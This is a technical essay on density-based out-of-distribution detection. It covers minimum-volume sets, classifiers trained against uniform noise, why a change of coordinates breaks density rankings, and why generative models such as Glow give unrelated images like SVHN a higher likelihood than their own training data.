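Many statisticians would motivate the density threshold without any second hypothesis. They look for the smallest region $A$ that contains, say, 95% of $P$, and treat everything outside it as abnormal:

$$\min_{A}\ \text{vol}(A) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(A) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The solution $A$ is the set of points where $p(x)$ is above some threshold $t$. It is called a minimum-volume set, an idea that *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) traces to Einmahl and Mason (1992) and Polonik (1997). Any other region $B$ that contains the same share of $P$ is larger. The part of $A$ outside $B$ holds the same probability as the part of $B$ outside $A$, but the first has a density above $t$ and the second has a density of at most $t$, so the second takes up more volume. *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (2025) credits Polonik with proving that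 the solution is unique when the density is bounded.

Minimising the volume of the accepted region is the same as maximising power against uniform outliers, although this definition seems to concern only normal data. If outliers are uniform over a space of total volume $V$, the miss rate is the share that lands in the accepted region $A$, which is $\text{vol}(A)/V$. In the $2x$ example, the three tests with a 4% false alarm rate accept regions of length 0.80, 0.98 and 0.85. Subtracting these from 1 gives 0.20, 0.02 and 0.15, the powers against uniform outliers in the earlier table.

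The minimum-volume rule is the most powerful test if the outliers are uniform, but not against every alternative. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) sets up a test of a density $f_0$ against any other density and calls the rule the "uniformly most powerful test", which, taken literally, means that it has the most power against every alternative at once. The $2x$ example rules that out, since the rule does worse than flagging at random against outliers from $3x^2$.

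Some methods search directly for a small region instead of estimating the density, but they still measure its size by volume, so they also assume uniform outliers. Estimating the whole density usually takes more samples than finding one region. As Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, estimating the density amounts to estimating the minimum-volume sets for all values of $\alpha$ and then using only one of them.

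### A classifier that separates P from noise

The same assumption appears if one trains a classifier to tell real data from uniform noise. Suppose the inputs fill the unit cube, so that the uniform density is 1, and suppose the training set contains $\lambda$ noise samples for every real one. Let $c(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to "real". The usual training loss (cross-entropy) at a point $x$ is proportional to

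$$-p(x)\log c(x) - \lambda \log\big(1 - c(x)\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c(x)$ to zero gives $p(x)/c(x) = \lambda/(1-c(x))$, and hence

$$c^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+\lambda}.$$

This increases with $p(x)$, so the ideal classifier and the exact density put all inputs in the same order. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, state this as their Lemma 3. They also prove that two scores have the same AUROC for every possible pair of $P$ and $Q$ exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Replacing the noise by samples from any density $q$ that is positive everywhere gives their more general Lemma 2, in which the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ ranks inputs as $p(x)/(p(x)+\lambda q(x))$ does. (The main text of the paper prints the denominator as $q(x)+\lambda q(x)$, a misprint that the proof in the appendix corrects.)

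Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from the idea that anomalies "are not concentrated". Measuring how concentrated the data are at a point requires something to compare them with, so they introduce a reference distribution $\mu$ and define $h$ as the density of the data relative to $\mu$. An input $x$ is anomalous if $h(x)$ is at most some threshold $\rho$. They stress that "anomalies are actually modeled by both µ and ρ", and they point out that common methods such as Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates implicitly take $\mu$ to be uniform, which leaves the user to choose only $\rho$.

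They then prove that finding the region where $h(x) > \rho$ is a classification problem. If real data and samples from $\mu$ are mixed so that a share $1/(1+\rho)$ is real, the ideal classifier labels a point "real" exactly where $h(x) > \rho$. In the $2x$ example, the density at the edge of the flagged region is 0.4, so the mixture needs five real samples for every two uniform ones. The ideal classifier then gives both labels equal probability at $x = 0.2$ and labels everything below it noise. Practitioners had long added artificial "anomalies" to unlabelled data and trained a classifier to separate the two. Steinwart and colleagues justify this method, provided that the artificial samples come from the chosen $\mu$ in the right proportion, and warn that other ways of making them may lead to bad performance.

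The framework also lets us score detectors without real outliers, by drawing samples from $\mu$ and measuring the share that a detector accepts. This share is the miss rate against $\mu$, and when $\mu$ is uniform, it is the volume of the accepted region. But the detector that wins a comparison with uniform $\mu$ is only the best at catching uniform samples. In one experiment, Steinwart and colleagues monitored a computer's outgoing network traffic for 16 months and described each hour by 12 features, such as the number of sessions and the average number of bytes per session. They would have liked to choose $\mu$ to fit the anomalies that matter in security, but they used the uniform distribution because two of the methods in the comparison couldn't work with any other.

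### What classifiers trained on noise detect

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the equivalence in practice. They trained a classifier to separate CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise and compared it with the likelihoods of two generative models trained on CIFAR-10, the autoregressive model PixelCNN++ and a variational autoencoder (VAE). The AUROCs were as follows.

| Outliers | PixelCNN++ likelihood | VAE likelihood | Classifier against noise |
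|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blurred noise | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Other object classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Varied photographs (OpenImages) | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Varied photographs (80 Million Tiny Images) | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

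All three detectors are perfect against uniform noise, the only outliers for which the theory gives any guarantee. On the other seven sets they average 0.57, 0.58 and 0.46, about the same as guessing.

The columns also differ from each other, even though the ideal classifier and the exact density would give identical AUROCs. They differ because photographs are too easy to separate from uniform noise. The classifier's loss fell almost to zero within a few passes through the training data, after which training had little effect on the scores of real images. A sample of uniform noise has practically no chance of resembling a photograph, so the classifier was never trained on noise close to the images it later had to rank. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the differences to random fluctuation.

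The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the exact density of CIFAR-10 images. That density might rank SVHN images low or high, and the three columns don't show which. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that learning to recognise static teaches a network almost nothing about unfamiliar photographs. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a binary classifier against OpenImages instead, its AUROC was 0.96 on both SVHN and faces, but only 0.59 on CIFAR-100.

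### Uniform in which coordinates?

So far, "uniform" has meant uniform in $x$, and the choice of coordinate matters. Suppose a machine drills holes at uniformly random points on a round plate of radius 1, and an inspector records each hole's distance $x$ from the centre. A thin ring at distance $x$ has an area proportional to $x$, so the distances have density $2x$. An inspector who flags low-density distances at a 4% false alarm rate will flag every hole within 0.2 of the centre.

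A second inspector records the squared distance $y = x^2$. Since a hole falls within distance $x$ of the centre with probability $x^2$, the values of $y$ are uniform between 0 and 1. Every hole has the same density, so this inspector has no reason to flag one rather than another. A third inspector records $y = x^4$. The probability that $y$ is below $u$ is $\sqrt{u}$, so the density of $y$ is $1/(2\sqrt{u})$, which equals $1/(2x^2)$ at distance $x$. This is lowest at the edge of the plate, so at the same false alarm rate, the third inspector flags holes more than 0.98 from the centre.

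| Recorded value | Density of $P$ at a hole at distance $x$ | Flagged at a 4% false alarm rate | Outliers uniform in the recorded value, as a density in $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $2x$ | $x$ below 0.2 | $1$ |
| $x^2$ | $1$ | no preference | $2x$ |
| $x^4$ | $1/(2x^2)$ | $x$ above 0.98 | $4x^3$ |

All three inspectors know the exact distribution of the holes, and each can calculate the others' measurements from their own. They disagree because each uses a different outlier distribution, shown in the last column. In the second row, this distribution is $P$ itself, so no detector can tell outliers from normal holes. Flagging the centre would be a good idea if the machine's program made the common error of picking a uniformly random distance and a random angle. This error crowds the holes towards the centre, and the resulting outliers are uniform in $x$.

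The general rule is the change-of-variables formula, which also gives normalizing flows their likelihood. If $f$ is an invertible map from the old coordinates to the new ones, then

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = p(x)\cdot\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. A linear change, such as converting metres to feet, multiplies all densities by the same number, so only nonlinear changes can alter their order.

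Such changes are common with images. Standard image files store roughly the square root of light intensity, and a researcher could just as well work with the intensity itself. Squaring a stored value $v$ divides its density by $2v$. So if every pixel value in one image is half the corresponding value in another, switching to intensities raises the darker image's log-density relative to the brighter one's by exactly 1 bit per dimension, or 3,072 bits for a CIFAR-sized image.

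### Any ranking is a density ranking

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) generalize this observation in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They start with classification, where a label belongs to the object regardless of how it is recorded. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after conversion to another file format, and with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a classifier should learn the correct labels from either format. They think that being an outlier should work the same way, and propose that, with infinite data and capacity, the result of an anomaly detection method "should be invariant to any continuous invertible reparametrization". Density thresholding violates this principle, as the example of the three inspectors shows.

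Their Proposition 1 shows how badly it fails. Let $p$ be positive on a convex region, and choose any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. Then there are coordinates in which the density of $P$ at each point $x$ equals $s(x)$. The proof constructs them by changing only the last of the $D$ coordinates, from $x_D$ to

$$\int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt.$$

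This stretches space by a factor of $p(x)/s(x)$ at each point, and dividing $p(x)$ by that factor leaves $s(x)$. In the drilling example, choosing $s(x) = 1$ gives the coordinate $x^2$, and choosing $s(x) = 1/(2x^2)$ gives $x^4$. Le Lan and Dinh also describe a malicious choice, in which $s$ is 0.1 inside a ball of ordinary inputs that holds less than half of $P$, and 1 outside it. (A smooth approximation makes $s$ continuous.) In the resulting coordinates, density thresholding flags the inputs in the ball as outliers.

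The construction can also be used to find the outliers against which a given score is optimal. Outliers that are uniform in the new coordinates have density proportional to $p(x)/s(x)$ in the old ones, so the likelihood ratio of $P$ against them is proportional to $s(x)$. Thresholding $s$ is therefore the likelihood-ratio test against these outliers, however the score was designed. Zhang and Wischik apply this result to detectors that flag an input when a classifier's predicted probabilities are spread over many classes, as measured by their entropy $H(x)$. These detectors are optimal against outliers with density proportional to $e^{H(x)}p(x)$, and Zhang and Wischik say they know of no work on what such outliers would look like. The outlier distribution isn't unique, since $s^2$ ranks inputs as $s$ does and corresponds to $p/s^2$, but in every case outliers are most common relative to $P$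 where $s$ is low.

Requiring $P$ to have a standard shape in the coordinates, such as the Gaussian of a normalizing flow, isn't enough to fix them. Proposition 2 of Le Lan and Dinh shows that in two or more dimensions, for any two points inside the region, there is a continuous invertible map that leaves $P$ unchanged and exchanges the densities of the two points.

The proof works in three steps:

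1. Map $P$ to a uniform distribution on a cube. To do this, replace the first coordinate by its cumulative probability, the second by its cumulative probability given the first, and so on.
2. Stretch the cube, if necessary, until a ball centred midway between the two points contains both of them and lies inside the stretched cube. Then swirl the ball. Each point turns around the midpoint by an angle that depends only on its distance from the midpoint. The angle is half a turn at the distance of the two points, so they change places, and it shrinks to zero at the surface of the ball. Swirling preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform.
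3. Undo the stretching and the mapping of the first step. $P$ is back in its original form, but each of the two points now sits where the other one was.

The drilled plate is a one-dimensional example, though in one dimension a map of this kind can't swap an arbitrary pair. Suppose a fourth inspector draws the chord through each hole at right angles to the radius and records half its length, $y = \sqrt{1-x^2}$. The density of $y$ is $2y$, just as the first inspector's density for $x$ was $2x$. Both inspectors flag values below 0.2, so the first flags holes near the centre and the fourth flags holes near the edge, with $x$ above 0.98.

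### White pixels and dark grey pixels

Le Lan and Dinh also construct a case in which the density of pixel colours conflicts with what people see. Each pixel has three colour values, and the mixture contains three kinds of pixel. Black pixels are uniform on the cube from 0 to 10 in each value, which has a volume of 1,000. White pixels are uniform on the cube from 255 to 256, and dark grey pixels on the cube from 10 to 11, both of which have a volume of 1. Dark grey pixels make up a share $\beta = 10^{-4}$ of the total, and of the rest, a share $\alpha$ is white. The three densities are

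$$\text{white: } (1-\beta)\,\alpha, \qquad \text{black: } \frac{(1-\beta)(1-\alpha)}{1000}, \qquad \text{dark grey: } \beta.$$

The example requires white and black to have the same density, so $\alpha = (1-\alpha)/1000$, which gives $\alpha = 1/1001$. The paper gives $\alpha = 1001^{-3}$, which must be an error, because white would then have a density of about $10^{-9}$, far below that of dark grey, and the density detector would flag white pixels, as people expect. With $\alpha = 1/1001$, white and black both have a density of about 0.001, the value the paper reports for them, and dark grey has 0.0001.

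Le Lan and Dinh generate 15,625 pixels and arrange them in a square. On average, the corrected mixture would produce about 16 white pixels and one or two dark grey ones. The white pixels stand out against the black, while the grey ones are nearly invisible. A density detector flags the grey pixels, but it can't flag the white ones without also flagging black ones, because they have the same density.

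The detector isn't obviously wrong here. Dark grey is the rarest of the three kinds, about ten times rarer than white. White looks like the outlier because people group dark grey with black, but the mixture contains no such knowledge of human vision. Different coordinates can supply it. If one squares the colour values to approximate light intensity, white's density falls by a factor of about 14,400 relative to dark grey's. White then has the lowest density of the three, about 1,400 times lower than dark grey's, and the density detector flags the white pixels. I think this is a reason to choose coordinates carefully, but less clearly a reason to give up on density.

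### Is invariance too much to ask?

Le Lan and Dinh's principle covers every continuous invertible map, including swirls that no engineer would apply, and they acknowledge that people rarely design input features to confuse a density detector. A defender of density can argue that pixel values are a sensible choice, since nearby values look similar and the range has natural limits, and that a detector should not ignore this.

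The principle is aimed at density, but by Proposition 2 it rules out any detector that depends on $P$ alone, unless it flags everything or nothing. The map in the proof leaves $P$ unchanged, so such a detector must flag the same locations before and after the map is applied. But the map swaps the two points, and the principle requires each point to keep its status, so both must have the same status. This holds for any two points.

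The analogy with classification fails here because labels stay attached to objects when the coordinates change, while unlabelled samples from $P$ carry nothing comparable. With enough labelled data, the labels determine the right answer in any coordinates. More data and larger models therefore make the choice of coordinates irrelevant to a classifier but do not reduce its effect on an OOD detector. So the principle is too strong as a test that a good detector should pass. It works better as a demonstration that knowledge about outliers has to come from outside the training data, as Le Lan and Dinh also conclude. If the builder states that knowledge as a density $q$, the stretching factor appears in both $p$ and $q$ and cancels in their ratio.

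Pixel coordinates can represent photographs well and help describe which images resemble each other, but that is no reason to expect outliers to be uniformly distributed in pixel space. Thresholding density in pixel space assumes they are. Images drawn uniformly from pixel space look like static, while the outliers a food classifier receives are often ordinary photographs, such as users' selfies.

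In other problems, volume is meaningful. If dust specks settle evenly over the surface of the drilled plate and a camera mistakes some of them for holes, the false holes are uniform by area, so area is the right coordinate for the inspector. (It won't help in this case, since the real holes are uniform by area too.) With a handful of features, reasonable people will also tend to choose similar coordinates, and the detectors will mostly agree. If two choices differ in local stretching by at most a factor of 2 for each feature, then for 12 features, as in the network traffic example, relative densities can shift by a factor of up to 4,096, which is large, but an extreme outlier could still stand out. For 3,072 pixel values, the same factor of 2 compounds to $2^{3072}$. Choosing sensible coordinates is therefore a decent defence in low dimensions but a weak one for images.

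Looking only for rare points doesn't avoid the problem either, because whether a point is rare depends on the coordinates, just as whether outliers are uniform does. The inspectors disagree about which 4% of the holes are the most unusual, and none of them has made a mistake.

Thresholding also assumes uniform outliers in autoregressive models, which assign probabilities to discrete pixel values. Renaming the possible images doesn't change their probabilities, but the uniform distribution still depends on which files are possible, because it gives each one the same probability. An image format with finer steps for dark values can express more distinct dark images, so a uniform choice among files produces dark images more often. Le Lan and Dinh make the same point about text, where the probability of a sentence depends on how the model splits it into units.

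### Outliers outside the support of P

These problems don't affect inputs outside the support of $P$, which a detector can flag without causing false alarms. Their density is zero and stays zero when space is stretched or squeezed, so a detector that knows $p$ exactly and flags low values catches them in any coordinates. For example, a hole 1.3 units from the centre of a plate with radius 1 has zero density for all three of the inspectors who recorded $x$, $x^2$ and $x^4$, including the one whose density was the same for all ordinary holes.

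Le Lan and Dinh exclude this case by assuming that $p$ is positive everywhere. They argue that trained density models spread some probability over the whole input space, and that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to two separate image sets makes both densities positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that in-distribution images and outliers have separate supports, and therefore blame the failures on badly estimated models.

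Even if the supports are separate, the guarantee holds only if the density outside the support is exactly zero. Suppose a model of the drilled plate spreads a total probability of 0.001 evenly over the impossible distances between 1 and 2. Its density there is 0.001, which is lower than at almost every real hole, so the detector works nearly perfectly. If we then measure distance on a scale that is unchanged up to 1 and compressed by a factor of 10,000 beyond it, the model's density for the impossible holes becomes 10. No real hole has a density above 2, so the detector ranks every impossible hole above every real one. Nobody would use such a scale for a single distance, but for an image with 3,072 pixel values, compressing each value by only 1% multiplies the density by about $10^{13}$. The detector can therefore fail even if the model gives impossible images a much smaller total probability.

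## Why generative models give unrelated images high likelihood

A generative model trained on one set of images often gives a higher likelihood to images from an unrelated set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) unexpectedly found this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* when they used modern models to test Bishop's proposal to flag low-density inputs. They trained versions of the normalizing flow Glow, small enough for a single GPU, on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST. They then scored held-out images from each training source, as well as SVHN images with the CIFAR-10 model and MNIST images with the Fashion-MNIST model. The table gives average bits per dimension (lower means more likely).

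| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unrelated images (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| One constant image (mid-grey or black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixel values | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 uses 1.075 fewer bits per dimension for SVHN house numbers than for new CIFAR-10 images, or about 3,300 fewer bits per image. The histograms show nearly the whole SVHN set shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few extreme images can't explain the gap. A Glow trained on CelebA faces also gives SVHN higher likelihood than its own data, and one trained on ImageNet does the same for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The autoregressive PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder show the same reversal. Constant images, in which every pixel has the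 same value, get the highest likelihood.

Swapping the datasets removes the effect. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihood than SVHN images, and a Glow trained on MNIST gives images of clothing lower likelihood than handwritten digits.

Likelihood therefore does much worse than chance at detecting outliers when a flow is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured an AUROC of 0.055 for Glow and 0.060 for RealNVP, a similar flow. Flagging high likelihood instead of low would give about 0.94. But that rule would score about 0.01 with SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, where Glow's ordinary AUROC is 0.991, and it would accept images of pure static.

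Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. SVHN's higher likelihood in Glow came from the volume term (the determinant), so they trained a version in which that term is the same for every input. SVHN still had the higher likelihood. Stopping the training early would not have helped, since the likelihood curves for the two datasets never cross during training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged.

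### Same mean, smaller variance

Their own explanation uses a quadratic approximation. Expand the model's log density around a point $x_0$, and suppose that both image sets have $x_0$ as their mean. The linear terms then vanish on average, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[C\,(\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P)\big],$$

where $\Sigma_Q$ and $\Sigma_P$ are the covariance matrices and $C$ contains the second derivatives of $\log p_\theta$ at $x_0$. If the log density curves downwards, a $Q$ with less variance than $P$ has the higher average. For the constant-volume Glow, with SVHN as $Q$ and CIFAR-10 as $P$, the right-hand side becomes

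$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,a_1^2 + 6.5\,a_2^2 + 14.5\,a_3^2\right).$$

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels, summed over all positions. The $a$'s depend on the trained weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the flow's Gaussian. Because the weights enter only as squares, the expression cannot be negative, whatever their values. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

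In a test of this explanation, pulling the pixel values of images towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The ImageNet result also fits, because ImageNet has the largest variance and the model trained on it assigns higher likelihood to every other dataset tested than to ImageNet.

However, the derivation assumes equal means (some differ by nearly 38 of the 256 pixel levels) and treats pixels as uncorrelated. The second assumption matters a lot. For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 under $P$ and a correlation of 0.99, while under $Q$ they have the same means, variance 0.5 each and no correlation. Although $Q$ has lower variance in each pixel, the difference between the pixels, divided by $\sqrt{2}$, has a variance of only 0.01 under $P$ and 0.5 under $Q$. Typical samples from $Q$ therefore fall far outside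 the narrow band that contains most of $P$'s probability. If both are Gaussian, the average log density of $P$ is about 24 nats lower on $Q$'s samples than on its own.

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, illustrated this objection with a ball in the hole of a ring. The ball has the same mean as the ring and less variance in each direction, yet the two don't touch. They also fitted a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10. Its average log-likelihood was 5,060 on CIFAR-10 test images and about −199,000 on SVHN, and it separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.0. The quadratic formula is exact for a Gaussian, so the difference from Nalisnick and colleagues' analysis must come from the correlations between pixels and the differences in mean, which they left out. The greying experiment shows that shrinking an image towards the mean raises its likelihood,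 but not that SVHN's house numbers are shrunken CIFAR-10 images.

### Entropy and average likelihood

A more general account needs no approximation. The entropy $H(Q)$ of a distribution is the average of $-\log q(x)$ over its own samples, and it is large when the distribution spreads over many different inputs. Write $\log p = \log q - \log(q/p)$ and average over samples from $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)] = -H(Q) - D(Q\|P).$$

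Here $D(Q\|P)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier discussion of distances. For samples from $P$ itself the divergence is zero, so their average is $-H(P)$. Outliers therefore score higher on average exactly when

$$H(Q) + D(Q\|P) < H(P).$$

Ideally, a detector would respond to the divergence, which measures how badly $P$ describes the outliers. But their average log-likelihood also depends on the entropy of $Q$, which has nothing to do with $P$. Outliers that vary little among themselves have low entropy, which raises their average log-likelihood, and a moderate divergence may not cancel the increase.

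*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) used this identity to explain the reversal. Researchers normally ignore the entropy of the data because training can't change it, but it differs between image sets. For a trained model $P_\theta$ that fits $P$ imperfectly, the condition becomes $H(Q) + D(Q\|P_\theta) < H(P) + D(P\|P_\theta)$.

The narrow Gaussian from the first section makes a good check. Let $P$ be $N(0,1)$ and $Q$ be $N(0,\varepsilon^2)$. In natural logarithms,

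$$H(P) = \tfrac12\log 2\pi + \tfrac12,\qquad H(Q) = \tfrac12\log 2\pi + \tfrac12 + \log\varepsilon,\qquad D(Q\|P) = \tfrac{\varepsilon^2-1}{2} - \log\varepsilon.$$

The logarithms of $\varepsilon$ cancel in the sum, so $H(Q) + D(Q\|P) = \tfrac12\log 2\pi + \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}$, which is below $H(P)$ whenever $\varepsilon < 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average log density is −0.924 for the outliers and −1.419 for samples from $P$. Zhang and Wischik print the constant in these averages as $+\tfrac12\log 2\pi$, but it should be negative. The error adds the same amount to both averages, so it does not affect their conclusion.

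In high dimensions, the reversal tends to appear in almost every pair of an outlier and an in-distribution input, rather than coming from a few inputs that dominate the average. If the standard deviation of $Q$ is 0.9 in a single dimension, the AUROC of the exact density is 0.47, close to chance. With 3,072 independent dimensions that each differ this way, the gap in average log density grows to 292 nats, while the difference in log density between a random outlier and a random in-distribution input has a standard deviation of only about 50. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that, for a gap $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the outlier scores higher with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. Here this bound is 97%, and the actual probability is practically 1.

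The identity also explains the asymmetry. Suppose the average ranking were reversed in both directions under exact densities, so that $H(Q) + D(Q\|P) < H(P)$ and $H(P) + D(P\|Q) < H(Q)$. Adding the two inequalities gives $D(Q\|P) + D(P\|Q) < 0$, which is impossible because divergences are never negative. So with exact densities, the average ranking can be reversed in at most one direction.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, since entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but the results of Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Their Glow model trained on SVHN uses an average of 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images. This average equals the entropy of the data plus the model's divergence from it, so SVHN's entropy is at most 2.057 bits per dimension. The model trained on CIFAR-10 averages 2.389 on the same images, so its divergence from SVHN is at least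 0.332. By the same reasoning, CIFAR-10's entropy is at most 3.464. If both entropy bounds are about equally loose, the entropies differ by about 1.4 bits per dimension, over four times the 0.332 extra bits used when the CIFAR-10 model replaces the SVHN model on SVHN images. Better models would lower both bounds, so these numbers are only indicative.

A change of coordinates does not change $D(Q\|P)$, but it changes the two entropies, in general by different amounts, so whether the inequality holds depends on how the images are represented. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest looking for representations with lower entropy before scoring by likelihood.

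This account has an important, acknowledged gap. If $P$ can never produce a house number, then $D(Q\|P)$ is infinite, and a perfect model would give SVHN an average log-likelihood of minus infinity. Real models don't, so bad fit may be part of the cause, and the identity alone can't show whether the exact density would also rank SVHN above images from $P$.

Just and Ghosal's results with a Gaussian suggest something similar. Each image set's entropy is the same whichever model scores it, so if Glow reverses the ranking and a Gaussian doesn't, the difference must come from the divergences. With Fashion-MNIST as the training set and MNIST as the outliers, the Gaussian reached an AUROC of 0.865 and a small autoregressive flow reached 0.918. A flow of the same type with about thirty times as many parameters fitted the training images much better, but its AUROC was only 0.735.

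### What flows learn about pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause inside the flows. RealNVP and Glow consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image, $x_{\text{id}}$, as it is, and a neural network uses that part to compute a shift $t$ and a scale $s$ for the rest:

$$y = (x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}}))\cdot e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}.$$

The log-likelihood includes the sum of the $s$ values, so training favours large scales. But a large scale also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, which lowers the likelihood under the final Gaussian. A layer can therefore use a large scale without a large penalty only if $-t$ closely predicts the hidden pixels.

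If a layer's output goes directly to the Gaussian, a pixel value with prediction error $r$ contributes $s - \tfrac12 r^2e^{2s}$ plus a constant to the log-likelihood. The best scale satisfies $e^{s} = 1/|r|$ and yields $-\log|r| - \tfrac12$. Halving the error on every pixel value therefore raises the log-likelihood by 1 bit per dimension, about the size of the likelihood gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

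In most layers the hidden pixels are interleaved with visible ones, as in a checkerboard, so the network can predict them from their neighbours. This works on any image with smooth regions. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on Fashion-MNIST and plotted its predictions, which were accurate for both Fashion-MNIST and an MNIST digit. Large patches of a single colour are the easiest to predict. SVHN and MNIST images often contain them, and a constant image is one such patch.

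When the whole top or bottom half of the image was hidden, the flow's first layer predicted the missing half badly, as expected. The second and third layers reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits, although a network trained on clothing can't infer the top half of a 7 from the bottom half alone. They could do this because the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decodes it.

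If these shortcuts cause the reversal, blocking them should reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues tried two changes:

- With a masking scheme that divides the image into quadrants, so that information has to pass through several layers before it returns to the same quadrant, Fashion-MNIST scored higher than MNIST on average. For CelebA against SVHN, the likelihoods became similar, with SVHN still slightly ahead.
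- They squeezed the layer's network through a narrow bottleneck, so that it could no longer copy its input to its output. As the bottleneck narrowed to 50 and then 10 units, the likelihood of MNIST fell while that of Fashion-MNIST stayed the same. Again the CelebA model improved without quite putting faces above house numbers.

This is good evidence that pixel prediction contributes to the reversal. But the reversal can't be specific to coupling layers, because PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, which have none, also reverse the ranking. PixelCNN also predicts pixels, so a similar mechanism seems likely there.

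Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a RealNVP on high-level features from an ImageNet classifier instead of on pixels. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose to 0.73, and for models of CelebA or SVHN features it was almost 1. These features have 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the images, so high dimension can't be the only cause of the failure on pixels. The features do contain outside knowledge, because the classifier's training on labelled photographs determined which differences between images they preserve.

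### Lowering the likelihood of chosen outliers

Flows can be trained to give one kind of outlier low likelihood, but in experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, this did little to separate other outliers from the training data. They trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images and lower that of SVHN house numbers to a fixed floor. The two sets separated cleanly, but CelebA faces received about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images. When they lowered the likelihood of CelebA instead, SVHN overlapped with CIFAR-10.

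Training on in-distribution data alone provably doesn't determine the likelihood a model gives to other images. For any bounded density $p$, finite training set, and finite list of other images, there is a second density that equals $p$ on every training image, and so has the same training likelihood, but is as high as one likes on every listed image. The construction keeps $p$ unchanged in tiny balls around the training images, which hold less than half of the probability, and moves the rest into even smaller balls around the listed images. Which density training finds depends on the architecture and the optimiser, which were designed to produce good images.

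### High density, little probability

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers higher density than its own samples, yet it never generates them. This is possible because a region's probability is its average density times its volume, so a very small region can have a huge density and still hold almost no probability. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that this happens particularly with "simple" outliers, because they vary in fewer directions.

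A mixture of two well-separated Gaussians in three dimensions shows how rare outliers can have higher density than in-distribution samples. The in-distribution component has standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller $\varepsilon$ in the third, so it is shaped like a thin sheet. The other component has a very small weight $\delta$ and is shaped like a thread, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. The density is higher at the centre of the thread than at the centre of the sheet whenever $\varepsilon < \sigma\delta$. With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, it is ten times higher, yet only one sample in a million comes from the thread.

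The local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which one can move from a point while staying in the high-density region. It is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the thread. This also explains why the reversal occurs only when the outliers have the lower dimension. If they varied in more directions than the training data, high density on them would add up to a lot of probability, and the model would generate them.

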